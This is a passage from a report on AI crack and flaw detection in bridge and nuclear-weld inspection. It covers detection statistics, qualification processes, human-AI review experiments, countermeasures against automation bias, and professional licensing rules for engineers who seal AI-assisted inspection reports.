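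| AI, pixels anywhere in the image count | 33.2 mm | 182.8 mm |
| AI, only pixels on the crack count | 78.9 mm | 427.9 mm |

They conclude that the AI's crack detection is comparable with regular visual inspection. The third row supports this, but the fourth supports it less well. The comparison is also loose because the people and the software examined different cracks. An inspector had already found every crack in the AI's test, and a human had chosen where to point the camera, so the test contained none of the cracks that inspectors overlook. Some of the test photographs had also been in the training data. However, the researchers included photographs in which the crack was invisible and only an inspector's markings showed that it was there, which counts unfairly against the software.

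False alarms were a bigger obstacle. The detector flagged 69 percent of photographs that had no crack, even after extra training on its own earlier false alarms. That may be no worse than a false alarm on 2 percent of tiles. Most of the photographs were 4,608 by 3,456 pixels, enough for about 63 tiles of the size the model processed. If each sound tile independently had a 2 percent chance of setting off a false alarm, about 72 percent of sound photographs would contain at least one. A buyer comparing two products has to check that both vendors counted by the same unit, whether tiles or photographs.

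One way to reduce these errors is to identify cracks by how they move. The method in the 2024 augmented-reality study uses a short video taken while traffic crosses. A crack opens and closes under load, so points on either side of it move apart and back, while a scratch or rust mark keeps its shape. The inspector wears a headset and can try different thresholds on the spot. The researchers tested the method on laboratory specimens. Caltrans' *Human-centered Steel Bridge Inspection enabled by Augmented Reality and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a multi-state project that builds on this work and adds models trained on images. Tests in the laboratory and on bridges in several states are due to finish by September 2027. Caltrans also anticipates savings if drones could find cracks without an inspector at arm's length and federal regulation changed to permit it. Supporting that case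 will require detection results, which the Caltrans note does not contain.

The most careful recent tests come from nuclear power, where inspectors look for flaws in welds by sending ultrasound into the metal and reading the echoes. For the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), Elen and colleagues at two US national laboratories tested a commercial AI system on welds with known flaws. They collected the data by the same procedure used for the system's training data, which favored the system. It missed three of about 40 flaws, a detection rate of 92.5 percent, with a 95 percent confidence range of 81 to 99 percent. Its precision was 44 percent, so more than half of the flaws it reported were not real.

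A newer version, which the laboratory received in mid-2025, found every flaw. If it was again tested on about 40 independent flaws, the formula supports a detection rate of at least 93 percent. But Elen reports in *Evaluation of Automated Data Analysis Systems for In-Service Inspections* that the newer version also gave more false calls. These two results alone don't show whether the vendor built a better model or only lowered the threshold. To find out, a tester would need to compare the two versions across a range of thresholds or at the same false alarm rate.

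### Structures unlike the training data

The model that missed all 128 flaw images had been trained on data from a flat steel plate with four saw cuts in it. It was tested on a pipe section with cracks grown by thermal fatigue (repeated heating and cooling). It flagged none of the images, but its accuracy was still 73 percent because 352 of the 480 images were sound.

The failure would have been hard to predict. Elen and colleagues also took a model trained on the same plate and tested it on a different section of steel pipe, which had both saw cuts and thermal fatigue cracks. It found 262 of 270 flaw images with no false alarms. A second design, which looks for anything abnormal, found 268 of 269 but flagged 56 percent of the images without flaws. So an owner can't assume that software that worked on one pipe or girder will work on a similar-looking one.

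More varied training helps. When the laboratories altered the training images by shifting them, adding noise and changing the signal strength, the anomaly detector's scores rose from between 0.6 and 0.98 to between 0.97 and 0.999, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An earlier paper, *Classification of Ultrasonic B-Scan Images from Welding Defects* (Sun, Jacob and Ramuhalli, 2024), found that accuracy was low for small flaws and for flaws inside the weld. Retraining a model on saw cuts made it perform well on other saw cuts, but retraining can fix a gap only after someone has noticed it.

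In the Kompanets study, the bridge photographs with cracks mostly showed welded joints, while those without cracks often showed other parts of the structure, with more gaps and shadows that resemble cracks. This probably explains some of the false alarms. Many of the photographs with cracks also contained an inspector's pen marks around the crack. A model that relied on pen marks would score well in the test but be useless on a bridge that nobody had inspected yet, so the researchers chose a design that processes small patches of the image instead of the whole scene.

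### How the nuclear industry qualifies AI

Nuclear plants have a formal process for this called qualification, which an inspection method has to pass. It normally combines a written technical justification with practical trials on test pieces containing known flaws. *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021), Recommended Practice 13 of the European Network for Inspection and Qualification (ENIQ), adapts the process to AI that learns from data. It is guidance for plant operators, vendors and the bodies that approve methods.

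ENIQ's guidance covers AI used as a second reader, as a filter and entirely alone. ENIQ concludes that every use needs qualification. This includes the second reader, because its results may influence the people doing the analysis, even though that analysis goes ahead anyway. For a filter, the trials concentrate on detecting and locating defects, because the AI takes over responsibility for the areas it doesn't flag.

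The developer first specifies which defects the system must find and the smallest size it must detect. The technical justification then describes the algorithm, how it might fail, and the training data, including any simulated flaws. With conventional methods, a developer can use physics to explain why a certain crack reflects sound weakly, test a few of the cracks that are hardest to detect, and infer how the method will perform on the rest. Nobody can reason this way about the inside of a trained model, so ENIQ expects the justification for an AI system to rely more on experiments. The sample sizes above therefore matter more for AI than for conventional methods.

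Training then stops, and the developer freezes the software under a version number. The blind trial uses separate data, and the developer has no advance information about the flaws. ENIQ recommends including flaws smaller than the target size, to see how much margin the system has, and flaws that are especially difficult to detect. For AI, these include types that were rare in the training data, even if a person would spot them at once. The pass mark may be 100 percent detection of flaws at or above the target size.

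Learning can continue only in a second copy, and inspectors may not use that copy's results until it has been qualified as a new version. ASTM (2021), which publishes industrial standards, similarly limits its guide on assisted defect recognition to systems whose software stays fixed after qualification.

Frozen software gives the same output for the same data every time, whereas an inspector who concentrates hard during an exam may be careless on a cold Friday. But this consistency has a drawback that ENIQ doesn't discuss. Software that misses a crack in one survey will probably miss it in the next, unless the crack has grown or the image has changed. If three different teams each have an even chance of finding a crack, and their chances are independent, all three will miss it only one time in eight.

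Sweden has used this process. In 2025 the Ringhals nuclear plant used AI to screen ultrasonic data from the openings in reactor vessel heads. Trueflaw, a Finnish company, and EPRI, the electric power industry's research institute, developed the system, according to ASNT's *AI Takes on Key Role in Qualified Ultrasonic Testing*. The Swedish Qualification Centre approved it. According to EPRI Journal's *From Hours to Minutes* (2025), the AI first had to find every known flaw in the blind samples. The analysts then took their part of the test with access to the AI's flags and all the data, and all of them passed.

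The analysts checked all the data at first because they didn't trust the AI, but within several days they were confident that it was missing nothing. At the second outage, the plant relied on it from the start. In earlier field trials, the AI had flagged about 3 percent of the data. The plant's use of the system is the strongest example so far of an owner using AI as a filter with a regulator's approval. But EPRI helped build the system, and EPRI's journal does not report how many flaws the blind test contained. A perfect score means little without that number. A few days of double-checking is also weak evidence about misses, since flaws in this equipment are rare.

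ENIQ suggests watching the false alarm rate as a cheaper way to spot trouble after approval. Sound areas vastly outnumber flaws, so if conditions drift away from the training data, the change should appear first in the false alarm rate. In the example of 10,000 tiles, the normal count of 199 false alarms would vary by about 14 either way from survey to survey, so a jump to 300 would stand out, while nobody would notice misses rising from 2.5 to 5. The pipe section where the model failed is an exception, because false alarms there stayed at zero. An owner should therefore worry as much about a sudden drop in flags as about a sudden rise.

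### Running such a test for bridges

ENIQ says that its principles also apply outside nuclear power, but they would be harder to apply to bridges. Ringhals used one scanning procedure on dozens of similar openings, while a state's bridges differ in age, paint, dirt and light. The federal bridge rules also don't provide for an outside body like the Swedish Qualification Centre, which holds the test pieces and decides whether a method passes.

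The Purdue frame would be a good place to start. A state could fly a drone along the same girders, run a frozen version of the software on the photographs, and compare its results with those of the 30 inspectors on the same 70 cracks. That would remove most of the doubt about whether the software and the inspectors did the same task. But only 20 of the painted cracks were longer than 3.5 inches, and finding all 20 would support a detection rate of only 86 percent. To show a rate of 90 percent even with one miss, the state would need 46 long cracks. Several states could share the cost of making more cracks, and someone other than the vendor should keep their locations secret.

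Passing would then support using that version, with that camera at that distance, on painted steel girders with similar details. It would not show how well the model works on weathering steel or concrete decks, which would need separate tests. A vendor that later changed the model would have to repeat the test, preferably on cracks its developers had never seen.

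## Keeping the human check effective

A detector that passes such a test will still miss some cracks and flag some undamaged steel, and people have to correct both kinds of error. How well they do this depends partly on how the owner arranges the work, because people inspect differently once they have seen a machine's answer. Researchers have run only a few experiments on this effect involving bridges or cracks, and most used simulations or small groups. Larger studies come from factories, hospitals and online tasks, which only partly resemble structural inspection.

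### Experiments with bridges and cracks

In a University of Iowa experiment, Dalilian and Nembhard had participants inspect a simulated bridge by drone, either with an AI that was 80 percent accurate or with no AI (*Cognitive and behavioral markers for human detection error in AI-assisted bridge inspection*, 2024). They recorded biometric and behavioral data to identify what was associated with missed defects. Vigilance, intensity of mental processing and how people scanned the scene all affected performance. They describe the risky gaze patterns separately for work with and without AI, so an inspector who has learned to search well alone may need some retraining to search well with AI flags on the screen.

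Dalilian's dissertation, *Empirical investigation of biometric and behavioral indicators of human performance* (2024), proposes a monitoring system that uses brain-wave readings, eye movements and drone-control inputs to predict when an inspector is failing to see a crack. Few inspection firms would ask their staff to wear brain sensors, but eye tracking during image review seems feasible.

Kim, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *An Exploratory Study on Crack Detection in Concrete through Human-Robot Collaboration*, measured accuracy directly, but with only six participants. Each drove a small wheeled robot around an arena for three minutes and counted the cracks in printed pictures of concrete, watching through the robot's camera. They did this once with plain video and once with a model, trained on 500 images, that drew a green box around each crack it detected. With the AI, average accuracy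 rose from 60 to 90 percent, and all six improved. Their ratings of mental demand fell from 7.8 to 3.2 out of 10, but their frustration hardly changed, partly because of false alarms.

The participants were probably not inspectors, since the researchers first had to teach them what a crack looks like. They also reported a total, so someone who missed a crack and counted a harmless mark could still have given the right number. Three minutes is too short for anyone to become complacent, so the study provides little evidence about the fifth hour of a real review.

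In *Drone-based Augmented Reality Platform for Bridge Inspection* (2020), Van Dam, Krasner and Gabbard had 28 people, with an average age of 27, follow a drone's fixed route through a virtual-reality model of a bridge and pick out patches of dots representing defects. In some trials, boxes or outlines marked the targets, though imperfectly. Participants found more targets with boxes than without. Misses, which the researchers analysed separately, were lower on average with the markings, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers also suggested that a box around one defect may lead people to overlook an unmarked defect next to it, which should be tested separately.

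A newer Japanese proposal would change the inspector's job more deeply. In *Bridge Inspection Support Framework Incorporating Human Reliability*, Murata, Koizumi and colleagues (2026) want AI to draw candidate crack lines on photographs of a bridge deck, so that inspectors can check these instead of searching the whole surface. The inspector would still measure the cracks and judge the deck's condition. Murata and colleagues reason that people make lapses in long, repetitive searches and that dismissing a false alarm is safer than recovering from a miss, so they trained their model to favor false alarms over misses.

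On six test images, the model marked between 53 and 70 percent of the crack pixels, allowing an error of 0.3 mm. The researchers report that it rarely missed a whole line-like crack, which matters more to an inspector than the pixel count. They have not yet tested the workflow with practicing inspectors. Its safety will depend on whether inspectors keep examining the parts of the deck where the AI has drawn nothing, because otherwise they will check only what it has marked.

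### Evidence from other checking tasks

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland, who had an average of almost 14 years' experience. Each worker had at most 35 minutes to judge 200 photographs of circuit boards, 28 of them defective. All the workers saw an AI quality score for each board, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap highlighting the regions where the AI suspected a defect.

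Workers who had only the score found 82 percent of the defective boards. The AI alone found 92.9 percent, so these workers would have caught more defects by accepting every flag. Workers with heatmaps found 93 percent. The experiment had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the score on its own helped or hurt.

**Software testing.** Zhang, Xu and Pan (2025), in *Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models*, asked 276 people, recruited online and mostly aged 18 to 30, to find defects in images from video games. Each person checked 40 cases, some with help from OpenAI's GPT-4o and some without. Average accuracy was 41.3 percent without AI and 62.7 percent with it.

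The gain disappeared when the AI was wrong, and in this experiment missed defects did more harm than false alarms. When the AI misjudged the type of defect, testers scored 20.3 percent with its help and 32.2 percent without. When it missed a defect, they scored 24.6 percent with its help and 34.8 percent without. When it flagged a defect that did not exist, the scores were almost the same, at 26.3 percent with its help and 27.3 percent without.

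In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues randomly assigned 2,784 online workers to different versions of a checking task. The workers compared greenhouse gas emissions figures with tables in company reports and marked each figure correct or incorrect. The researchers made up the errors and presented all the figures as AI output. Half the workers had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one. They missed more errors than the other workers but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68 percent against 66). The difference in accuracy disappeared after the researchers controlled for the workers' characteristics.

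A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no difference, but workers who were skeptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it. Workers caught 82 percent of spelling-type errors, such as confused digits, but only 31 percent of errors they could not recognize without understanding the reporting rules.

**Breast cancer screening.** The largest trial is also the most encouraging. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) tested AI-supported reading against the usual reading by two radiologists in Sweden. The trial randomized 105,934 women, according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026). According to Lund University, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists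 would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

Screening with AI support detected 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it, and the false alarm rate was 1.5 percent in both groups. Cancers that appeared between screenings, many of them presumably missed earlier, occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. The difference was not statistically significant, but it was enough to show that the AI-supported method was no worse. An earlier analysis found that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 percent, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*.

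In this trial a radiologist read every mammogram, and the AI removed only the second reader from low-risk images. The result therefore supports using AI to direct human attention, but not leaving images unread. Because the trial compared two whole ways of working, it also doesn't show how well radiologists did on the cancers that the AI had scored as low risk.

### The share of defects that gets past both

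A defect can escape a person and an AI working together in two ways. Either the AI misses it and the person does too, or the AI flags it and the person wrongly dismisses the flag. Let *m* be the AI's miss rate, *c* the chance that the person also misses a defect that the AI missed, and *r* the chance that the person dismisses a correct flag. Then

team miss rate = *m* × *c* + (1 − *m*) × *r*.

Suppose that the AI misses 5 percent of defects, a person working alone misses 20 percent, and people dismiss 2 percent of correct flags. If the two checks are independent, the person also misses 20 percent of what the AI missed, and the team misses 0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.02, or 2.9 percent of defects. If the person misses 60 percent of what the AI missed, the team misses 4.9 percent. If the person sees only the flags, they miss everything the AI missed, and the team misses 6.9 percent.

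All three results are much better than 20 percent. But the AI may do worse in the field than in its test, and the right-hand column below shows what happens if it misses 25 percent.

| How the person works | AI misses 5% | AI misses 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Checks everything, independently of the AI | 2.9% | 6.5% |
| Checks everything, but misses 60% of what the AI missed | 4.9% | 16.5% |
| Sees only the flags | 6.9% | 26.5% |
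| Works alone, without AI | 20% | 20% |

With a bad detector, a person who sees only the AI's flags misses more defects than a person working without AI. With these figures, that happens once the AI misses more than about 18 percent of defects. A person who checks everything independently is far better protected, since the team's miss rate rises only from 2.9 to 6.5 percent.

The game-testing results give a rough idea of how large *c* might be. Testers without AI scored 41.3 percent overall but 34.8 percent on the cases the AI missed, so those cases were harder for people too. Testers who had seen the AI report no defect scored 24.6 percent. *c* was high partly because people and machines struggle with the same images, and partly because the AI's answer discouraged people from looking. If the odds of detection fell in the same proportion for an inspector who normally finds 80 percent of defects,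 that inspector would miss about 35 percent of what the AI missed. When the AI both misdescribed the scene and misjudged the defect, testers scored 9.8 percent, and by the same calculation the inspector would miss 62 percent. Online testers who spent about nine seconds on an image are a poor model of a bridge inspector, but their results suggest that the 60 percent in the table is not far-fetched.

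Specialists may do better. In a second experiment, Senoner and colleagues showed 113 radiologists 50 chest X-rays, seven of which had lung lesions. The AI found five of the seven, and the radiologists found 6.3 on average (90.4 percent). Even if the radiologists accepted all five correct flags, they must have caught about two-thirds of the lesions the AI missed. That estimate depends on only two X-rays, though, and the AI was weak enough that the radiologists had good reason not to rely on it.

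Dismissed flags, the other term in the formula, get less attention but can matter more. In the Siemens factory, the AI flagged 26 of the 28 defective boards, while workers given only a score found about 23, so they must have dismissed at least 12 percent of the correct flags. If *r* were 12 percent instead of 2, and everything else stayed as in the first row of the table, the team would miss 12.4 percent of defects, nearly all of which the AI had found. An owner who pays for a better detector without improving the review of flags could therefore see little benefit.

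### Why the results differ

Defects were common in most of these experiments, so people were often reminded to look for them. About 90 percent of the game images contained at least one, and four of the seven figures on which Beck and colleagues scored their workers were wrong. In the earlier drone survey example, about 9,750 tiles carry no flag and two or three of them contain a crack, or about one in every 3,900. Reviewing them all would take more than 13 hours at five seconds a tile, the average time the Siemens workers took for a circuit board.

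A better detector makes automation bias worse, because the reviewer finds even fewer errors. Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies of this bias in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*. They note that people often stop evaluating a system's output critically once they see it as highly reliable, and that overload makes them less likely to verify it. They also cite earlier work showing that the harder an answer is to verify, the more likely people are to trust it when they shouldn't. Checking a weld flagged in a photograph may require a lift and a lane closure, so by this reasoning bridge inspection is exposed to automation bias.

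The Swedish trial succeeded even though only seven or eight women in 1,000 had a cancer. One likely reason is that the radiologists had to read every image and give an opinion on it. Screening programmes also eventually find out about many of their misses, because a woman whose cancer was missed is often diagnosed within a couple of years. Bridge inspectors rarely get such feedback. A crack that nobody reported may go unnoticed for several inspections, and when someone finds it, it is hard to tell whether it was visible at the previous inspection.

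People do adjust when they see errors. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool that drew diagrams, with errors in 10, 30 or 50 percent of its attempts. Participants then bid for a chance to use the tool and win 50 cents if it succeeded. Average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents. The chance would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents if the error rates had stayed the same, so people lowered their bids as errors increased, but by much less than the tool's record justified. In the emissions experiment, workers who were given three wrong figures at the start were no more careful afterwards than those given three correct ones, perhaps because they had to notice the errors for themselves.

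Inspectors also tend to favor whichever answer takes less effort. If they can accept a flag with one click but must write a paragraph to reject it, they will tend to accept too many, which costs money but is fairly safe. It is more dangerous if rejecting takes one click and accepting means booking a lift, because tired inspectors then have a reason to decide that a crack is a shadow. Beck and colleagues' results suggest that the effect is real but modest, at least when the extra effort is only typing a number. Arranging a lift and a lane closure is much more work. An owner can reduce the temptation by having one person review the flags and another schedule the site visits.

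### Countermeasures

The simplest protection is to have people inspect before they see any flags. The software can withhold its results until the inspector has saved a first set of findings. An inspector who has already recorded a defect can't lose it by dismissing its flag. With the figures used above, this second-reader arrangement cuts the team miss rate from 2.9 percent to 1.4 percent. If complacency leads people to miss 40 percent of defects on the first look instead of 20 percent, the team miss rate rises to 2.8 percent and almost all of the gain is lost.

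The best evidence for this order of work comes from another breast screening study, ScreenTrustCAD. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, radiologists in that study read the mammograms without seeing the AI's results, and any image with a high enough AI score went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had picked it out. This arrangement did better than the conventional one, but the study did not compare it with showing the AI's flags first, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the order. The drawback for bridge owners is that having inspectors look first saves no labor.

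**Planted defects** would address the rarity of real ones. A supervisor adds images of known cracks to the reviewer's batch and later counts how many the reviewer reported. Airport security does something similar, using software to insert pictures of weapons into X-rays of real bags. None of the experiments described here tested the method, so the case for it rests mainly on reasoning.

The reasoning for planting test cracks is fairly strong. The share of planted unflagged cracks that the reviewer overlooks is an estimate of *c*, and the share of planted flagged cracks that the reviewer dismisses is an estimate of *r*. An owner needs both numbers for the formula, and ordinary inspection records don't provide them. Adding 50 unflagged cracks to the 9,750 unflagged tiles would also give the reviewer more to find, raising the rate from one crack in every 3,900 tiles to one in about 190. But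 50 cracks give only a rough measurement. If the reviewer overlooks 10 of them, the measured miss rate is 20 percent, with a 95 percent confidence range of about 10 to 34 percent.

Images with planted cracks have to match the rest of the batch in camera, light and dirt, or reviewers will learn to spot the fakes. They should also include cracks the AI missed in earlier tests, since the ones it found easily are probably easy for people too. The software must remove every planted crack before anyone writes the report, because one left in could lead to the closure of a sound bridge.

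Images can't show whether the crew on the bridge is paying attention, so owners need a different check on fieldwork. In a **random full re-inspection**, a second team inspects a randomly chosen structure without seeing the AI's flags or the first team's report. Suppose the first inspection reported 40 defects, the second found 35, and 30 appear on both lists. The first inspection missed 5 of the 35 defects found by the second, so its miss rate is roughly 14 percent. If the two teams' detections are independent, the structure has about 40 × 35 / 30, or 47, total defects. This estimate is usually too low, because a defect that is hard for one team to see is often hard for the other.

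Re-inspection is expensive, and owners learn little from small samples. An owner would need to compare about 180 defects to distinguish a team miss rate of 2.9 percent from one of 6.9 percent with reasonable confidence. A state could collect that many over a few years, but a small county probably could not. Even a small sample gives inspectors feedback, but the structures have to be chosen at random. If managers pick the structures they worry about, the results provide no information about the ones everyone assumes are fine.

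The least expensive check is to have software record how long a reviewer spends on each image. Someone who cleared 9,750 tiles in an hour spent about a third of a second on each and can't have examined them. The evidence for setting a minimum time is mixed. In the emissions experiment, workers who took longer let fewer errors through once the researchers had controlled for other characteristics, but they also rejected more correct figures, and the simple correlation between time and accuracy was close to zero. Reviewers can also spend a long time on an image without thinking about it.

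**Rotation** has even less direct evidence behind it, since none of these studies tried moving people between tasks. If attention fades during a long search, shorter sessions should help. A reviewer who has spent a week on flags may also benefit from a week of inspecting bridges unaided, at least to keep in practice. Changing who reviews each structure may also help, because a reviewer who has come to trust the software on one bridge may repeat its misses there year after year. In the emissions experiment, skeptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures, so it seems wiser to mix reviewers than to choose only skeptics, and to test each reviewer with planted defects.

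**Explanations** are the countermeasure software companies offer most often, and the one with the most contradictory results. The Siemens workers who saw heatmaps accepted more of the AI's correct judgments and overruled 96.9 percent of its wrong ones, compared with 86.4 percent for workers without heatmaps. The radiologists who saw heatmaps were more accurate overall, but their detection rate was unchanged and they overruled fewer of the AI's wrong judgments (50.8 percent, against 57.7 percent without heatmaps). A missing component on a circuit board is easier to confirm once it is pointed out than a faint shadow on a lung, and a hairline crack under rust is probably more like the shadow.

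More explanation can make people less accurate when the AI is wrong. In an experiment in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters who saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict on such cases had roughly half the odds of answering correctly compared with unaided raters. Raters who saw only the verdict did not do significantly worse than unaided raters. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes a method in which people answer smaller parts of the question without seeing the AI's answer. They did not show the same overreliance, but when the AI was right, people did much better if they saw its two leading answers instead. Romeo and Conti's review concludes that explanations often fail to improve decisions and that getting people to verify for themselves is more promising.

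Heatmaps need their own check. According to *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), most papers on industrial inspection present heatmaps that look right without testing whether the highlighted pixels drove the model's output. A heatmap can help a reviewer judge a flag, and so reduce *r*, but when the AI has missed a crack, the heatmap usually shows nothing there, which may add to the false reassurance.

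Giving reviewers information that doesn't come from the AI's verdict may be more useful. In the game-testing study, people who had the game's design documents and notes on possible defects as well as the AI scored 35.7 percent on the cases the AI had missed, about the same as unaided testers. People with the AI alone scored 24.6 percent. The result is shaky, because the same documents without the AI seemed to make people slightly worse on those cases. But the equivalent for a bridge would cost almost nothing. The reviewer could be given the last inspection report, the drawings and a list of the welds most prone to fatigue, and be required to record a finding for each of those welds whether or not the AI flagged it.

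An owner who can't afford all of this should start with the required findings at critical details, which make the reviewer look where a miss would be most dangerous. Planted defects come next, because they are the only affordable way to learn whether the reviewer is still catching what the AI misses. The owner should keep the results and the time records, which show when a check has begun to fail and may serve as evidence if a missed defect leads to a claim.

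## Signing an AI-assisted inspection report

Planted defects and time records help an owner see whether reviewers are still catching what the AI misses. The engineer who seals the report needs the same records, because a licensing board can ask for proof that the engineer controlled the work. Boards call this control "responsible charge," and so far they have applied it to AI mostly by explaining their existing rules.

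### What responsible charge requires

The model law of the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), whose members are US state licensing boards, defines responsible charge as direct control and personal supervision. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), a membership society, explains that an engineer in responsible charge takes part in the work from conception to completion and makes the engineering decisions or directs the people who make them. In NSPE's view, someone who only reviews finished documents is not in responsible charge.

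An engineer who only reviews an inspection report may not be able to tell what the inspection missed. Suppose a drone company sends an engineer a report that lists 12 cracks in a truss. The engineer can ask about those cracks, but nothing in the report shows that the drone never photographed the lower members, or that an operator raised the detection threshold to shorten the list. An engineer who had planned the flight and set the threshold would know both. Inspection reports are also harder to check than designs, because a reviewer can recalculate a beam from the drawings but can't verify the condition of a bridge's steel from a report alone.

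Engineers can still seal findings based on other people's observations if they directed those people, as engineers in Texas do. North Carolina has tightened its rule. According to NC Construction News' *Law*, hiring employees without adequately supervising them no longer satisfies the rule, and licensees must keep records of how they met their duties.

NSPE's ethics board applied these ideas to AI in Case 24-2, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. In that case, an environmental engineer used AI twice on one groundwater project. For a written report, the engineer gave the software the client's information, refined the draft with a few prompts, checked key facts against journal articles and edited the text. For the design plans, the engineer used a drafting tool that was new to the market and gave its output only a cursory review. The client then found that the plans had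 misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features required by local regulations.

The board decided that the engineer had kept the report under their direction and control but had not kept responsible charge of the plans. For the report, it criticized the engineer for uploading the client's private information without permission and for leaving out citations. The board compared using AI to directing an intern, where the engineer sets guidelines and constraints, challenges the recommendations, and accepts the result only after understanding it.

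In both tasks the engineer reviewed something the AI had already produced, so the timing of the review can't explain why only the plans failed. For the report, the engineer had monitored the site for more than a year, had chosen the material that went in, and could check each statement against a source. An inspection engineer can likewise check each defect the AI flags against the steel. But the client caught the safety features missing from the plans because regulations listed what the plans had to contain, and no such list exists for the cracks in a bridge.

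### North Carolina's guidelines

North Carolina's licensing board for engineers and surveyors approved its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* on July 16, 2025. The guidelines apply the state's responsible charge rule to AI.

Licensees must use only data that a licensee has verified as accurate and complete. For a drone survey, a licensee has to check that the photographs cover every member in the scope and are sharp enough to show a crack. The requirement probably does not apply to the photographs the vendor used to train the model, since the board refers to data that licensees provide. If it did, few engineers could comply, because vendors often do not disclose their training data.

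Licensees also need the authority to change or reject the work, both in progress and when finished. An ordinary software contract may not give an engineer that authority. If the vendor chooses the flagging threshold and delivers only the final flags, the engineer never sees the places that scored just below it and cannot ask for them.

The records must include the data inputs and outputs, the processing methods, assessments of the AI tool and the steps taken to validate its results. Evans (2026), the board's assistant executive director, stresses in the presentation *Rules of Professional Conduct* that the licensee must demonstrate responsible charge. An engineer who checked everything but wrote nothing down could therefore be disciplined. The board can restrict a licensee's area of practice, require more education or order a new examination. The board itself started only 12 percent of its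 164 cases in fiscal 2025, so a careless review will usually go unnoticed until somebody complains.

The fourth duty, the most unusual, is that a licensee who uses AI must "be capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program". The board also wants results that can be "fully understood, replicated, and, if necessary, reproduced" by the licensee. Evans puts it more bluntly, "Work must be reproducible without AI".

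The board uses "shall" for the general duty to reproduce the output, but "should" for much of the detail about oversight and records. The binding text is the conduct rule behind the guidelines, 21 NCAC 56.0701, which requires licensees to have full professional knowledge of the work, answer questions about their decisions and keep records. At least in Evans's summary, the rule does not mention reproducing anything without AI. In a disciplinary case, the board would presumably charge a breach of the rule and use the guidelines to explain how it applies to AI.

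### What binds and what only advises

Texas took a lighter approach. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024) treats AI like any other software tool and concludes that the existing rules are adequate. It advises licensees to check that AI outputs are complete, accurate and consistent with accepted engineering principles, but does not require them to reproduce the outputs. Completeness is a demanding standard for a list of cracks, because an engineer can't tell from the list alone whether any are missing.

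Newfoundland and Labrador's regulator, PEGNL, is stricter. Its *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026) warns that not following its guidelines could lead to discipline, and engineers cannot blame the software in disciplinary proceedings. They must test an AI tool on problems with known correct answers, look for the conditions in which it fails, and document the results. If nobody can inspect the tool's internal logic, PEGNL expects closer professional oversight and an independent review of outputs before anyone relies on them. Engineers must also record the tool, its version and its role in the work, and disclose its use when it materially influences what they deliver.

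PEGNL requires engineers who use custom or in-house models to show where the data came from. For products built on large language models or similar general models, engineers can instead show that they investigated the vendor. A crack detector that an engineering firm buys from a specialist company fits neither group neatly, so the firm would be wise to both ask for evidence about the training data and investigate the vendor.

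*Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025) is a mandatory professional standard for members of the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS), whose work includes inspecting buildings. It has applied to all members and regulated firms since March 9, 2026 (RICS, 2026). The standard uses "must" for mandatory requirements and "should" for best practice, which members may replace with something equally good. RICS will take the standard into account in disciplinary proceedings and expects that courts are likely to do the same.

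The RICS standard covers AI outputs with a material impact on the service. One of its examples is an output that recommends which part of a building to investigate for a fault, so AI that flags defects qualifies. A named and qualified surveyor must accept responsibility for using such an output and prepare or supervise a written decision on whether it is reliable enough. The decision must list assumptions and concerns, the reason for each concern, and anything that could lessen it. If the output is not fit for its purpose, the firm must tell the client in writing. The firm must also tell clients in advance when it will use AI. NSPE's ethics board found no duty to disclose AI use unless the contract requires it, though it suggested that engineers consider disclosing it when AI plays a significant role.

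The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) states in *Policy Statement 573* (2024) that AI cannot be held accountable and cannot replace a licensed engineer's judgment. In a magazine article on ethics, ASCE (2025) adds that overreliance on AI may tempt engineers to exceed their technical competence. Both texts offer principles but no specific steps for inspectors.

NCEES is still debating the matter, but its delegates adopted a position statement on AI in August 2025, according to the council's newsletter, *Licensure Exchange* (2025). The statement calls for independent checks of AI outputs before anyone uses them and urges state boards to write their own guidelines or rules. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent it to licensees under the heading *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026) and noted that Idaho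 had not adopted it into law or rule.

Some board members and staff doubt that the seal is enough. *Sorting signal from noise* (Campbell, 2026), by a member of Arizona's licensing board, lists failures of supervision and misuse of seals among the complaints that deserve immediate attention. In the same issue of the newsletter, Monica Gilmore, who runs Mississippi's board, asked whether holding engineers accountable for work under their seal is enough when AI has contributed to it. In NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2026), Chantell Cornett, a public member of Arizona's board, advised investigators to ask whether AI was the right tool, used in the right way, under proper oversight by a licensee who accepts full responsibility. She also warned them to expect inconsistent guidance from state to state.

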